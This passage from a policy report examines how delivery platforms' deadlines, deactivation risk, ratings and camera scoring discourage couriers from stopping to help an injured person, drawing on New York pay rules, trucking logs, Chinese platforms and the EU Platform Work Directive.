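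| Pays for the 12 minutes | $41.80 |
| Does both | $40.00 |
| Cuts the chance of deactivation to 0.1 per cent and changes nothing else | $8.00 |
| Does all three | $2.00 |

Almost all of the cost comes from the risk of deactivation, so paying only for the minutes changes little. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds even if the risk is much lower. At a 0.3 per cent chance, deactivation would still account for half of the cost.

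A courier's decision to stop in an emergency depends on how likely they think the platform is to deactivate them for it. Even if a platform never does this, couriers will keep guessing about the risk unless it tells them. A clear promise is easy for the platform to make, though couriers have to trust it.

The formula leaves out some costs. A courier who needs next week's income for the rent will probably fear a 2 per cent chance of losing it more than a certain loss of $40. Stopping may also mean a smaller tip or fewer offers. In *The Case for Regulating App-Based Work*, Dumesnil (2026) describes several months of part-time food delivery in which customers sometimes took back tips after delays and offers seemed to slow down. Rejecting a low-paying offer often meant waiting 15 to 20 minutes for another, a loss of $5.25 to $7 at $21 an hour. One person's experience can't show that the app caused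 the slowdown, but a courier has to decide whether to stop based on much the same evidence.

### What higher pay changed in New York

New York's couriers have some formal discretion. *Rules Relating to Contracted Delivery Workers* (2025), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, notes that local laws let food couriers limit the distance and route of their trips. Some apps also let them pause a shift. But Streetsblog NYC's *New York's Essential Delivery Workers Are Underpaid, Underappreciated, Victimized* (2021) reported that a pause could count as a missed shift, and that couriers could lose future shifts and eventually their accounts as a result.

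Couriers' average hourly earnings, including tips, have risen from $10.48 to $27.32 since the city began enforcing a minimum pay rate in December 2023, according to DCWP's *Delivery App Report* (2026). If unpaid minutes were the main reason couriers hurry, they should now hurry much less.

A city report published in October concluded that the threat of deactivation or a temporary lockout makes couriers take risks on the road, which suggests that many still feel they have to rush (Lebowitz, 2026, *'Really Precarious'*). One courier who reported through the Relay app that a car had hit him received a reply apologizing for the inconvenience and saying he would be deactivated. Another worker said DoorDash had told him he "wasn't driving his car fast enough" before it closed his account.

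These complaints don't show how often deactivation happens, but it is clearly not rare. In January 2026 New York City directed Uber to reinstate nearly 10,000 workers, according to NYC CLC (2026), the city's federation of trade unions. The city has roughly 80,000 app couriers. Dumesnil cites a Human Rights Watch survey in which over a third of gig workers had lost an account at least once, and nearly half of those cases were mistakes. Neither figure measures the chance of deactivation after a single stop, which is probably far lower. But a courier who has seen colleagues lose their accounts by mistake has good reason not to treat that chance as zero.

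Higher pay can make the fear of deactivation worse, because workers have more to lose. Suppose a deactivated courier goes four 40-hour weeks without work. The loss is about $1,680 at $10.48 an hour and about $4,370 at $27.32. A 2 per cent chance of deactivation therefore means an expected loss of about $34 at the lower rate and $87 at the higher one. A city that raises pay should protect accounts at the same time. New York's new deactivation law, which takes effect in January, requires reasons, notice and an appeal for permanent bans, but lets companies impose temporary lockouts without explaining them.

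### Hurry and the man in the doorway

The formula assumes that the courier notices the injured man and weighs the cost of stopping. Someone in a hurry may not notice him, or may not weigh the cost. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, tested how hurry affects helping among students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk in one building, then walked to another to record it. Some were to speak about careers for seminary graduates, and the others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a man whom robbers have left half dead.

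Before the students set off, an assistant told some that they were already late, others that the people next door were ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. The researchers had a man slump in a doorway along the route, where he coughed twice and groaned as each student passed.

Five of the eight students with time to spare offered some kind of help (63 per cent), as did 10 of the 22 in the middle group (45 per cent). Only one of the 10 who were late helped. In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students recalled that the man might have needed help. Some said they had not seen the scene as an ethical decision at the time. Others seemed anxious after passing him, and had apparently chosen to go on because somebody was waiting for them. Darley and Batson attribute their failure to stop to "conflict, rather than callousness".

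No student would have lost money by arriving late. So even if a platform made sure that couriers lost no money by stopping, some might still ride past because a customer is waiting and the countdown is running. The platform would also have to give them more time or display the countdown less prominently.

This famous experiment was small. If one more of the 10 late students had helped, the difference between them and the unhurried students would no longer be statistically significant in an exact test. An error in the random assignment also put too many students in the middle group, and one of the main analyses combined that group with the unhurried one.

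The study's data can't show that thinking about the Good Samaritan makes no difference, although people often retell it as proof of that. Of the 19 students who prepared a talk on the parable, 10 helped, compared with 6 of the other 21. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a helping rate about 6 percentage points lower among those who prepared that talk to one 54 points higher.

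Later experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. In some games with money, people who had to decide quickly gave more to a common fund, while in others the time limit had no effect. These games limited the time to decide, whereas the seminarians could take as long as they liked to decide but had somewhere to be. Couriers often face both pressures. The Princeton experiment also deliberately left it unclear whether the man in the doorway needed help, and blood on a face is harder to overlook. Hurry plausibly makes couriers less likely to help, but the 10 per cent figure from Princeton cannot be applied to a delivery platform.

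### Injuries among New York's couriers

Hurry can also injure couriers. CUNY SPH's *NYC delivery workers injured at more than five times the national rate* (2026), a September announcement from the City University of New York's public health school, describes a survey of delivery workers. They said that the apps' control over the pace and conditions of their work had severely harmed their health.

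The headline figure is alarming, but by itself it is weak evidence about the apps. The national average includes millions of desk workers, who face less danger than anyone who cycles through Manhattan all day. Couriers who have had an accident also have more reason to answer a survey about injuries, so the rate can depend on how researchers recruit people. The comparison is fair only if both figures count injuries of similar severity over the same length of time.

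CUNY SPH's *Study reveals higher injury and assault rates* (2024) describes an analysis of 1,650 New York delivery workers whom the city surveyed between October and December 2021. About 22 per cent reported an injury at work and 21 per cent an assault, and both were more than twice as common among people on e-bikes or mopeds as among those in cars. After adjustment for other differences, workers who relied on delivery as their main or only job were 1.61 times as likely to report an injury as those who relied on it partly.

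This fits the formula, since losing the account does more harm when it is the only source of income. Abreu Plasencia, Cohen and colleagues (2022) describe a similar mechanism, in which couriers accept jobs that are too risky because they fear unpaid downtime. But people with no other job may also ride for more hours or at more dangerous times, and a one-time survey can adjust for such differences only as well as it measures them. The CUNY researchers called for more research on how pressure from the apps raises the risk of injury. A platform could help by lengthening delivery windows in randomly chosen districts and comparing injuries there with those in the rest of the city.

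### Truckers and the electronic clock

American truckers offer evidence of what happens when regulators strictly enforce one time limit and leave the rest of the schedule unchanged. Long-distance drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window. For decades they recorded their hours on paper, and many recorded false ones. From December 2017, federal law required most of them to use an electronic logging device connected to the engine. The government predicted that this would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

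The sociologist Karen Levy, who did years of fieldwork among truckers for the book *Data Driven*, argues that the devices dealt with a symptom, because truckers broke the rules largely to make a living while being paid by the mile. Companies also connected the logs to systems that let managers watch drivers and press them to keep moving. Levinson points out in *'Data Driven' Review* that the limits on hours and the mandatory breaks stayed the same.

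Suppose a truck driver plans to cover 660 miles in 11 hours, averaging 60 miles an hour. If the driver waits four hours at a warehouse loading dock, only 10 hours of the 14-hour window remain, so the driver has to average 66 miles an hour or stop 60 miles short. The driver could have hidden the extra hour in a paper log, but with an electronic log can make up the time only by driving faster. Land Line, a truckers' magazine, adds that paper logs worked in 15-minute steps while electronic ones count seconds, which makes it more stressful to find parking before the clock runs out.

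Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied the effects using inspection and crash records. In EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019), they report that the worst violations of the hours rules fell by roughly 36 per cent soon after the mandate began, and by more than 50 per cent once inspectors enforced it strictly.

Crashes did not fall with them. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that crashes rose 11.6 per cent among independent owner-operators and 9 per cent among carriers with two to 20 trucks. Unsafe-driving infractions rose at carriers of every size, and most at small and medium-sized ones that had not used the devices before. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports the researchers' explanation that many drivers sped to cover more miles in their strictly monitored hours.

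The crash result is less certain than the compliance result. Raw crash totals in an early version of the study averaged 1,717 a week before the mandate, 1,912 during the first months of light enforcement and 1,703 under full enforcement, according to The Truckers Report's *Whoops*. The light enforcement period fell in winter, when roads are worse, so these totals alone don't show whether the mandate caused more crashes. Comparing carriers gives better evidence because most large ones already used electronic logs, so the mandate changed less for them.

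FreightWaves' *DOT* reports that the transport department has said confounding factors make the mandate's effect on safety hard to isolate. According to the same article, the share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45 per cent in 2018 to 5.07 per cent in 2023. The rise is consistent with Scott and colleagues' explanation, but the comparison starts after the mandate took effect and runs through a pandemic. There is fairly good evidence that strict enforcement moved the pressure from hours to speed, but weaker evidence that it made the roads more dangerous overall.

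Truckers' own proposals focus on the rest of the schedule. In testimony to a US Senate committee, OOIDA, the owner-operators' association, asked for overtime pay and more truck parking as well as repeal of the mandate. Overtime pay and parking could both be provided without giving up accurate records. Overtime pay would make a wait at the dock expensive for the company, and more parking would let a driver stop early without hunting for a space.

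A delivery platform could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose it adds an emergency pause that extends the deadline for the current order by 12 minutes, but the courier is carrying two more orders whose deadlines stay the same. The courier could stop for the injured man but would then have to race through traffic to deliver the other orders on time. The platform has to extend every later deadline too, or give the other orders to someone else.

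### Longer windows and fewer fines in China

Chinese delivery platforms became the best-known example of unrealistic deadlines. Tech Brew's *When Algorithms Run the Workplace* reports that couriers for Ele.me and Meituan said in 2020 that their apps directed them to speed or ride against traffic to meet delivery goals. After a public outcry that September, Ele.me gave customers a button to grant five or ten extra minutes, and Meituan promised eight minutes of flexibility. The following year, regulators told platforms to relax their deadlines. In 2025, Meituan said it would phase out fines for late orders by the end of the year.

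Ele.me's button gave couriers more time only if the customer agreed, which a courier can't ask for while giving first aid, whereas Meituan's flexibility didn't require anyone's permission. Abolishing fines removes only the second term of the formula, which is $1.80 of the $46 in the invented case. If the platform replaces the fine with lost points, and the points affect who gets orders, the penalty may be as large as before. Anyone who wants to copy the policy should check couriers' current pay and order records, since announcements don't show whether couriers ride more slowly.

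A platform that adds eight minutes to every delivery can use them to give the courier another order. Extra time protects judgement only if the dispatch software has a rule against filling it with more work.

### Paying for waiting time

New York's pay rule covers waiting as well as delivering. Seyfarth's *New York City Enacts Various Laws Regulating App-Based Delivery Platforms* (2026) describes two methods a platform could choose between, with the rates in force in January. Under the first, it paid each courier at least $21.44 per hour of trip time, and paid its couriers as a group at least $21.44 for every hour they were logged in. Under the second, it paid each courier $35.73 per hour of trip time and nothing for waiting. The two cost the same when couriers spend 60 per cent of their logged-in time on trips, because 60 per cent of $35.73 is $21.44. Dumesnil notes that California's pay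 floor excludes waiting time.

New York's minimum pay depends on time, so a stop during a delivery can count towards it. At the current rate of $22.13 an hour, a 12-minute stop adds $4.43 to what the platform owes. For a courier on the minimum, that roughly cancels the first term of the formula.

It also gives the platform a reason to cut both waiting and slow trips. DCWP's *Delivery Worker Study* (2022) predicted that platforms would raise couriers' deliveries from 1.6 to 2.5 an hour, cutting logged-in time per delivery from 37.5 minutes to 24. Much of that reduction could come from less waiting, which is harmless except where couriers used the wait to rest or check the route. According to Lebowitz, the apps did start scheduling shifts, whereas couriers had once logged in whenever they liked. The complaint about the DoorDash driver who was too slow suggests that some of the pressure to hurry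 now comes from the risk to a courier's account instead of from unpaid minutes, much as pressure in trucking moved from hours to speed.

### Limits on quotas

Some American states regulate the pace of warehouse work. California's law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing. It also bars quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety laws. New York has had a similar law since 2023. A similar rule for couriers could forbid any deadline that a rider can't meet while obeying the speed limit and stopping at red lights. Regulators could use route data to check whether deadlines comply.

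It is hard to say how much the warehouse laws have helped. NYC Comptroller figures put injuries at the city's last-mile delivery facilities at 8.3 per 100 employees, compared with 2.4 for private employers nationally. Injury rates at these facilities were high after New York's law took effect, but without figures for earlier years this doesn't show that the law failed. A quota limit also leaves a gap, because a deadline that is reasonable for an ordinary trip can still leave no time to help an injured man.

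### Whether slack costs too much

The main objection to slack is that customers will pay for it. This is true of the crudest kind, which adds the same paid time to every order. Three spare minutes at $22.13 an hour would add $1.11 to the cost of each order, and much of that time would go unused.

Spare capacity shared among couriers is far cheaper. Suppose one order in 200 involves a justified 12-minute stop. Paying for those stops adds about 2 cents to the average order. If 100 couriers each make 2.5 deliveries an hour, together they will make 1.25 such stops an hour, taking 15 minutes in total. One standby courier could take over most of the affected orders, adding about 9 cents to the average order. The total is 11 cents, a tenth of the cost of padding every delivery. This would not work in a storm, when many couriers have to stop at once and the platform would have to delay or refuse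 orders.

New York's experience suggests that customers can tolerate higher labour costs. *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) reports 3.3 million orders a week, 700,000 more than in December 2023. Orders might have grown faster without the pay rule, and some customers may have paid more or stopped ordering. But shared slack in this example costs roughly 28 cents per hour worked, and the rise in hourly earnings was about 60 times that.

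Some couriers will also use paid stops for a cigarette. If they stopped ten times as often, the paid minutes would cost 22 cents per order, and the platform would need three standby couriers for every hundred, which would add 27 cents per order. The total of 49 cents is noticeable but less than half the cost of padding every order. A platform could pay for each courier's first 30 minutes of stops each month without asking questions, and ask for a short explanation after that. Those 30 minutes would cost at most about $11 per courier.

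A platform that suspects abuse should normally stop paying for the extra minutes. If it closes accounts instead, honest couriers have to consider the chance of being wrongly accused. If losing an account costs a courier $2,000, a 1 per cent chance of a false accusation adds $20 to the expected cost of helping someone.

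## Keep ratings from punishing justified departures

A platform can pay a courier for a 12-minute stop and still give that courier less work because of it, even if nobody means any harm. The app logs the stop but not the reason, so a customer watching the map may assume the courier was slacking and leave a bad rating. That rating lowers the score the dispatch software uses to assign jobs.

### How customers read the map

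The best evidence on this comes from *When Data Becomes Judgment*, an interview study by Yibo Meng and colleagues of 23 customers and 17 couriers of Chinese food delivery platforms. Each had at least six months' experience, and the interviews lasted 45 to 65 minutes. The researchers asked people to recall memorable deliveries and say when they had felt something was wrong. To avoid suggesting answers, they didn't ask customers directly about locations, times or routes.

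Customers brought these up anyway. One described watching a dot that did not move and feeling that the courier was stalling or busy with another order. Another saw a courier turn round and stop somewhere else, and concluded he was "playing tricks" by fitting in someone else's delivery. Customers also treated the estimated arrival time as a promise. One thought couriers who missed it should face penalties for breach of contract.

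Couriers explained the same traces differently. A dot may stop because the restaurant is slow, the building is hard to get into or the phone has lost its signal. A detour around a traffic jam appears on the customer's phone as a "bent line". But customers are sometimes right to be suspicious. One courier acknowledged that some colleagues take winding routes because they have accepted too many orders, but maintained that most odd routes have innocent causes.

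Couriers who know how customers interpret the map change how they ride. One knew faster shortcuts but often kept to the app's route, because the shortcuts had no signal and the courier would have disappeared from the customer's map. Others cut their pauses short, moved a little while waiting, or delivered the order most likely to draw a complaint before a closer one.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the platform had banned the shortcut. The courier knew a better route but didn't take it because of how disappearing from the map would look. A courier with that worry may also hesitate to stop for 12 minutes to help a stranger, because the map would show them standing still.

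Some customers, however, doubted the platform's data, and some couriers behaved the same regardless of what customers could see. The study had 40 participants, recruited through social media, so it can't show how common either response is. Because it did not pair customers with the couriers who had served them, the researchers also could not check who was right about a particular stop.

Meng and colleagues are cautious about applying their findings to other countries because they collected data only in China. Chinese customers may expect especially fast delivery, and a complaint can cost a courier money. Couriers may worry less about the map when their platform handles disputes more leniently, as Wolt's couriers did. Many apps show where a courier is but not why, so the researchers suspect that customers elsewhere also treat location data as evidence of a courier's behaviour. They leave this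 for others to test.

A study of a different service in South Korea gives some support to that suspicion. For *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers for Shucle, whose software combines several passengers' trips and changes the route as new requests arrive. Passengers blamed drivers for detours that the software had chosen, and their ratings counted towards the drivers' evaluations. To avoid complaints, some drivers took shortcuts or let passengers off near the designated stop. The system could log these departures without the reason, which made them look like disobedience. One driver admitted speeding to make up for delays.

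Shucle's drivers could explain a detour to their passengers in person, but a courier giving first aid three streets away can't explain the delay to the waiting customer, so the platform has to.

### Cameras that score drivers

Software assesses drivers for Amazon's delivery contractors using video from windscreen cameras made by Netradyne. Rosenblum (2026), in *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*, described the cameras as still in use in November. Fortune (2023) reported that they monitored drivers for 16 kinds of safety violation, and quoted a driver who had to pull over to take a sip of coffee.

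For *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021), Vice obtained the scoring rules from the year Amazon introduced the cameras. The camera recorded an event whenever a van was 0.6 seconds or less behind the vehicle in front, which is about 16 metres at 60 miles an hour. Contractors with the top rating, "fantastic", typically had no more than five of these events per 100 trips. One contractor said this rating was worth an extra 15 cents per package.

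Drivers complained that the camera blamed them when another car cut in front. The camera correctly detects that the gap is too short, but the driver did not cause it. If a car cuts in once on six trips out of 100, a contractor whose drivers make no mistakes still has six events. Netradyne's *Exclusively for Amazon DSPs* advertises alerts that are about 99 per cent accurate, but greater accuracy would not solve this problem. A current AI model could often identify from the same footage that the other car had caused the short gap, but this would help only if the scoring rules excused the driver.

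Some drivers adapted to the camera much as Chinese couriers adapted to the map. They stopped twice at junctions, first at the sign so the camera would register a stop, and then further forward, where they could see past a bush or a tree.

*What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026) reports similar, more recent complaints from drivers, who said the cameras could flag them for yawning, drinking water or having breasts that hid the seatbelt. Company records from a labour case show that Amazon ranks each contractor's drivers and uses yellow, orange or red to mark places where a driver has spent too long. Deion Steppes, a former driver, testified that Amazon marked him down for slow deliveries on a day when a customer had threatened him with a shotgun.

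Amazon told Eidelson that contractors and drivers can dispute anything they consider inaccurate. It also said that only a few trained staff review the footage, and that they do so after a specific safety event. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon’s AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul*, a contractor can appeal to have an event removed from its scorecard. But four drivers and a contractor told Vice in 2021 that appeals were usually impossible in practice. The contractor said there were too many events to review and little chance of overturning one.

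Amazon replied that its employees reviewed every appealed event by hand. Both accounts could be true, since Amazon's reviewers never see an event if the contractor employing the driver won't file an appeal. Amazon could help settle the question by publishing how many events drivers try to dispute, how many disputes contractors pass on and how many events it removes.

The time to correct a mistake may also be getting shorter. Lockridge (2026), in *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response to In-Cab Camera*, reports that Netradyne has added AI agents that respond automatically to camera data. A driver should be able to dispute an event before an agent acts on it.

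### The safety case for cameras

The cameras may well prevent injuries. According to Monash University's *Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries*, distraction and drowsiness contribute to four in ten serious injury crashes. Amazon said in 2021 that accidents had fallen by 48 per cent since it installed the cameras, and stop-sign and signal violations by 77 per cent. Netradyne claims that accidents among European fleets fell by 23 per cent within 12 months.

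Before-and-after figures from companies can't separate the effect of a camera from the effects of better training or easier routes. The fall in violations is also weaker evidence than the fall in accidents. Some drivers told Vice they covered the camera with stickers, which would reduce recorded violations without making anyone safer.

The Monash analysis covers monitoring systems in new cars, which can warn a driver without reporting to an employer, so even a large safety benefit would not show that companies need to score drivers on every event. Walton College's *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*, based on interviews with 25 managers and follow-up comments from drivers, concludes that safety technology works better when companies use it to support coaching. When companies integrate it badly, drivers may avoid it or rely on it too much.

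Amazon already rewards outcomes in Amazon Relay, its programme for trucking companies. Carriers with certain dashboard cameras earn an extra 2 to 5 cents per collision-free mile. A driver who stops beyond a sign to see round a tree loses nothing under this rule. But collisions are rare and partly a matter of luck, so the rule suits a fleet better than an individual driver.

### A record that keeps the reason

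A delivery platform could keep the reason attached to a stop as follows:

1. The courier gives a reason with one tap or a spoken word, such as "helping someone", "unsafe road", "threat" or "something else". A courier who has no hand free can do this after the delivery.
2. The app automatically records causes that the platform can already detect, such as a late handover by the restaurant or a lost signal.
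3. The platform suspends scoring for that delivery while it checks the reason. The delay, the rating and any complaint have no effect on the courier's offers in the meantime.
4. The customer sees a short explanation and a new arrival time before the app asks for a rating.
5. If the platform accepts the reason, it discards the affected marks and recalculates every score that used them. If a courier provides evidence about an older delivery, the platform corrects that too and restores any priority the courier lost.

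Customers and couriers in the Chinese study both asked for parts of this. One customer did not mind a late meal but wanted to know why it was late. One courier wanted the app to record when he arrived at the restaurant and when he left, so he would not have to keep explaining. Meng and colleagues also suggest showing a range, such as 15 to 22 minutes, instead of an exact arrival time. They note that some Chinese platforms already allow couriers extra time for waiting at traffic lights but don't show this to customers.

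When a platform lowers a worker's score, it should explain why. Privacy International's *Time to deliver answers*, an open letter from 12 organisations in January 2025, asked Just Eat Takeaway, Uber and Deliveroo to explain all their algorithmic decisions. Privacy International recommends giving specific reasons, such as how many deliveries the platform expected on a certain date and how many the courier made. The platform should say where its information came from, such as a customer's rating, and what would have changed the result. If it suspects a courier of faking a location, it should disclose whether other couriers also had GPS trouble. It should also give the courier contact details for a person who can deal with a challenge.

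These demands are sensible, but a specific explanation can still omit the reason a worker fell short. A platform could accurately tell a courier "We expected 20 deliveries and you made 17" without mentioning that the courier spent part of the shift with an injured man. The explanation should also list the reasons the courier gave and state whether the platform accepted them. Some workers have a legal right to an explanation or a review, but a platform can correct a score without waiting for a worker to invoke that right.

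### One delivery under two systems

Suppose a platform gives first choice of the busiest shifts to couriers who average at least 4.80 stars over their last 100 ratings. One courier averages 4.81. A restaurant is supposed to have a meal ready for this courier at 7:15 pm, and the ride takes 15 minutes, so the meal is due at 7:30.

| Time | Usual record | Record that keeps the reason |
|---|---|---|
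| 7:23: the restaurant hands over the food | The deadline stays at 7:30. | The app records the late handover and moves the deadline to 7:38. |
| 7:30: the courier stops for the injured man | The customer sees a dot that does not move. | The courier taps "helping someone". The countdown stops, and the customer learns that the courier has stopped for an emergency. |
| 7:42: the courier sets off again | The order is already 12 minutes late. | The app gives the customer a new arrival time of 7:50. |
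| 7:50: the courier delivers the food | The app records a delay of 20 minutes, and the customer gives one star. | The app records an on-time delivery. The customer still gives one star, but the platform holds the rating. |
| The next day | The average falls to 4.77, and the courier loses first choice of shifts. | The platform accepts the reason and discards the rating. The average stays at 4.81. |

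The usual average falls by 0.04 if the one-star rating replaces an older rating of five. At ten ratings a day, the one-star rating stays in the average for ten working days. Under the second system, the customer may still be annoyed, but the courier faces no penalty.

### How the better record could fail

Some couriers will lie, and to deter this, Meng and colleagues propose marking a reported obstacle as verified only if data from another courier nearby confirm it. This could work for a closed road, where several couriers would turn back at the same point, but it would rarely work for the man on the kerb. If another courier passes the spot once an hour on average, the chance that one passes during a 12-minute stop is only about 18 per cent, and even then the data would show only that someone rode past.

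The researchers have not tested the proposal, and they acknowledge that couriers could coordinate false reports and that an honest but unverified report may look more suspicious than no report. A platform would do better to accept reports by default and follow up with couriers who file far more than others working in the same area at the same hours.

Checking every report by camera would catch more lies but would greatly reduce couriers' privacy. Amazon has said that surveillance was never the intent of its camera glasses for drivers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out*), but a company could still use such footage to count drivers' pauses. The platform needs only the reason and the start and end times, and it should delete them once the dispute period ends. It should also keep the number of reports out of the courier's score, since Sohn and colleagues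 warn against turning workers' efforts to handle such problems into more metrics.

A fixed list will also miss some reasons. The categories Meng and colleagues suggest include blocked building access, restaurant delays, road closures and lost signals, but none of these covers an injured stranger or a customer with a shotgun. Couriers who choose "something else" should be able to leave a ten-second voice message, which a language model could summarise for the courier to approve. The model could also group similar messages so staff notice when the list needs a new category.

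Even a good list is useless if workers are afraid to use it. According to Vice, one of Amazon's contractors told its drivers that a single camera event would cost them their incentive pay. Drivers under such a rule have little reason to report a stop, and couriers who fear deactivation have even less. The platform can reduce the risk by excluding every delivery with a stop of more than five minutes from the score, whether or not the courier gives a reason. Some idle couriers would benefit, but if three deliveries in 100 include such a stop, the platform can still use the other 97 to tell whether a courier is persistently slow.

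## Put human review and worker influence into law and agreements

A platform that excuses couriers for justified stops can reverse that policy in its next software update. A law or collective agreement makes that harder. Many such rules now give a person a say in what an algorithm decides, but that person is seldom the courier.

Human oversight, human review and the frontline worker's own authority are easy to confuse because each gives a person some control over what the software does. Human oversight means that someone at the company watches the dispatch system and can correct it. Human review means that a person reconsiders a decision the platform has already made, such as closing the courier's account. The courier's own authority is the power to stop for the injured man while the countdown is still running. A platform could provide excellent oversight and review and still tell the courier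 to keep riding.

### Who may override under the Platform Work Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, has the most detailed rules. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Most of its rules on algorithms protect everyone who works through a platform, including the self-employed.

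Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how those decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. The staff who oversee the decisions must have the competence, training and authority for the job, "including for overriding automated decisions", and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

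The power to override therefore belongs to "persons charged by the digital labour platform" with oversight, and couriers do not get it. The directive lets the company choose these people, so a platform could appoint its dispatchers. A dispatcher like the one in the Illinois tornado case would then have clear authority to set aside an instruction, and protection from dismissal for using it. But the directive sets no time limit for an override, so a platform could probably comply by having a small office team review the previous month's decisions.

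The directive gives couriers some protection against retaliation. Article 23 forbids platforms to dismiss people for exercising their rights under the directive. Once a worker establishes facts that suggest this happened, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. Article 22 protects people who complain. Stopping for an injured man is not one of the directive's rights, so these articles do not help a courier if the platform cuts their offers because of the stop. They would help if the platform punished the courier for complaining about the cut.

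Article 12 addresses the countdown more directly. Platforms must assess whether their systems could cause accidents or psychological harm, take preventive measures and provide effective channels for reporting problems. They may not use automated systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers". A deadline that a courier can meet only by running red lights would seem to break this rule. But Article 12 leaves out the genuinely self-employed, because the directive defines "platform workers" as people in an employment relationship. Whether a courier is covered therefore depends largely on Article 5. It presumes that a courier is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

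Employees also keep their rights under the EU's general workplace safety directive of 1989, which contains something like a frontline override. When workers face serious and imminent danger to themselves or others and cannot reach a superior, they must be able to take appropriate steps based on their own knowledge. The employer may not penalise them for doing so unless they were careless or negligent. This fits a driver approaching a flooded underpass, but it is less clear that it covers helping a stranger whose injury has nothing to do with the delivery, because the directive is about safety at work.

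### Review within two weeks

Article 10 of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation. For the most serious decisions, the platform must give its reasons in writing no later than the day the decision takes effect. It must also name a contact person the worker can talk to about the decision. That person must have the authority to clarify the facts and reasons, but need not have the power to reverse the decision.

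A worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to answer in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. The deadline for correction can therefore pass before the answer is due. A courier who loses an account on 1 March and requests a review on 11 March may wait until 25 March for an answer, ten days after the platform should have corrected any mistake. National laws could fix this by requiring platforms to restore the account while a late review continues.

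A large platform can easily afford to have people make decisions about blocking and deactivating workers, though companies may object that there are too many. If each of the roughly 60,000 blocks and deactivations at Glovo's Italian subsidiary in 2022 had taken a person 15 minutes, the work would have occupied about nine full-time staff. At two minutes each, one or two people could do it, but they would hardly have time to read a courier's explanation. The directive requires "sufficient human resources" for oversight without giving a number, so regulators should ask how long reviewers spend on each case.

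Review works best when there is an obvious decision to dispute. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that a worker who slowly becomes less visible in searches has no single decision to challenge. Falling demand could also leave the worker's calendar empty. Wang suggests keeping records that link changes in a worker's ranking or eligibility to dates and to the work available at the time. A courier who got fewer offers after stopping for the injured man would need these records.

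Article 11 also excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses. According to Wang, that regulation requires platforms to disclose how they rank people and to handle complaints. A freelance driver may therefore have to work out which law applies before challenging a decision.

### National laws after the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Two days after the deadline, Haász (2026) reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had met it. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status.

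Some of the largest countries are far behind. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that eight governments, including Germany's and Denmark's, had not published a draft, and that France's labour minister had said France would miss the deadline. Germany's upper house had asked the government for a bill, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026). *Delivery workers demand stronger protections* (Simits, 2026) reports that 14 delivery workers' unions in Greece were still asking for stronger protections in October while the government prepared its law.

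The delay matters because a directive normally binds governments, and a courier cannot usually enforce it directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot create a two-week review procedure. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that implement a directive late. Simet and Bacciarelli note that it fined Germany €34 million for late implementation of a directive on whistle-blowers.

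Late laws may also be weak. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions have warned that some countries plan to weaken existing labour law. Under Article 26, the directive is not a valid reason to reduce the protection platform workers already have, and countries may give workers more protection than it requires. A government still drafting its law could therefore add a right for couriers to pause or leave a route in an emergency.

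### The Uber and Ola rulings

Couriers in countries that missed the deadline can still rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied directly throughout the EU since 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions when a contract requires them, for example, but the person affected can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

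Legal protection depends on what counts as software deciding "alone". In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this question in cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts because its software detected signs of fraud. It said that employees had examined the signals first. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court concluded that the employees' role had been little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they brought to the decision.

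European data protection authorities apply a similar test. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all relevant data. If a reviewer sees "20 minutes late, third time this month" and clicks "confirm", the decision is still in effect automated. A reviewer makes their own decision if they read the courier's message about the injured man, check when the stop began and can restore the account.

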